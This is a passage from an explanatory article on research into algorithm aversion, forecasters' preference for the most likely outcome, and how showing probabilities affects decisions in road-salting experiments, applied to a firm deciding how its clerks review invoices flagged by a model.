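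These participants were in effect applying the rule "act only when the risk of error is low" to the algorithm but not to themselves. An unpredictable task makes everyone's forecasts worse, so it isn't a reason to switch from the better forecaster to the worse one. In another study, reported by Chicago Booth, participants who believed that an algorithm would beat their own forecasts still rejected it after learning that it usually fell short of their performance goal. Berkeley Dietvorst, who led this research, argues that people ask whether the algorithm meets a target when they should ask whether it does better than human judgment. Step 4 makes this comparison between the model and the fallback.

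The same preference affects the forecasts people make. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies, which found that people tend to predict the most likely outcome, or something near it, even when the average is quite different. Its example is a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5 and favors the high ones. The average is 3.2, the median is 4 and the most likely number is 5. Someone who wants to minimize squared error should predict 3.2, even though that can never be exactly right, while someone who mainly wants to be right should predict 5.

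This can mislead a firm that adds up its employees' forecasts. Suppose a chain has 100 shops, and weekly sales of an expensive machine at each shop follow the same distribution as the random numbers. If every manager reports the most likely figure, head office will expect to sell 500 machines a week, when the average total is 320. Head office should ask the managers for the average sales they expect, or for a particular quantile if it is deciding how much to stock.

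Wanting to be exactly right is sometimes reasonable. A bettor who wins only by naming the correct score should predict the most likely one, and an invoice model that enters almost the right account number is useless. In many of Dietvorst's studies, the forecast had no consequences beyond its error, so participants were free to care about whatever they liked. But he also found that the preference for being exactly right influenced decisions when money was at stake. This preference costs a firm money when the firm's losses grow in proportion to the error, as they do for a buyer who overpays for a house.

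Other research has found that people can be willing to rely on algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people moved their own estimates further toward advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, even though they knew nothing about how the algorithm worked. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. The two lines of research are compatible, because people may prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgment to the algorithm's, particularly once they have seen it make mistakes. A firm could therefore have new clerks who accept everything the model produces and experienced ones who override it too often.

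### Does it help to show staff the uncertainty?

Psychologists have tested this with a version of the cost-loss problem. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports three experiments in which participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. For each night, they decided whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Some participants saw only a forecast of the lowest temperature. Others also saw the probability of freezing, advice on whether to salt, or both.

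Participants who saw the probability made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't, and they trusted the forecasts more. Larger forecast errors made people reluctant to salt, but less so if they saw the probability. Advice alone didn't improve decisions, but advice combined with the probability led to the best ones.

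PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes a later experiment on false alarms by the same two researchers, in which 354 psychology students could spend $1,000 a day on salting. The researchers varied how often the advice the students received was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing made the students more likely to follow the advice and better at deciding.

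Stating a probability doesn't always help. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) discusses an earlier experiment in which participants gained nothing from seeing the probability of freezing when it was low but still high enough to justify salting. LeClerc suggests that people may treat such small probabilities as zero. This is a particular concern for firms with expensive errors, because their thresholds for acting are low. For example, a clerk may approve an invoice without checking it after seeing that it has a 3% chance of being wrong, even though the firm's threshold for checking is 2.5%.

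The wording can also change how large a risk seems. LeClerc cites a study in which clinicians judged a psychiatric patient more likely to be violent after reading that 10 out of 100 similar patients would be than after reading that the chance was 10%. Words without numbers are worse, since people take "probable" to mean anything from about 50% to 95%. The salting experiments suggest that the firm should give its clerks both a recommendation and the number behind it, such as "Review this invoice. About 3 in 100 like it are wrong, and our limit is 2.5." The participants were playing a game, so the firm should first try the message on a few of its own clerks and count how many errors they catch.
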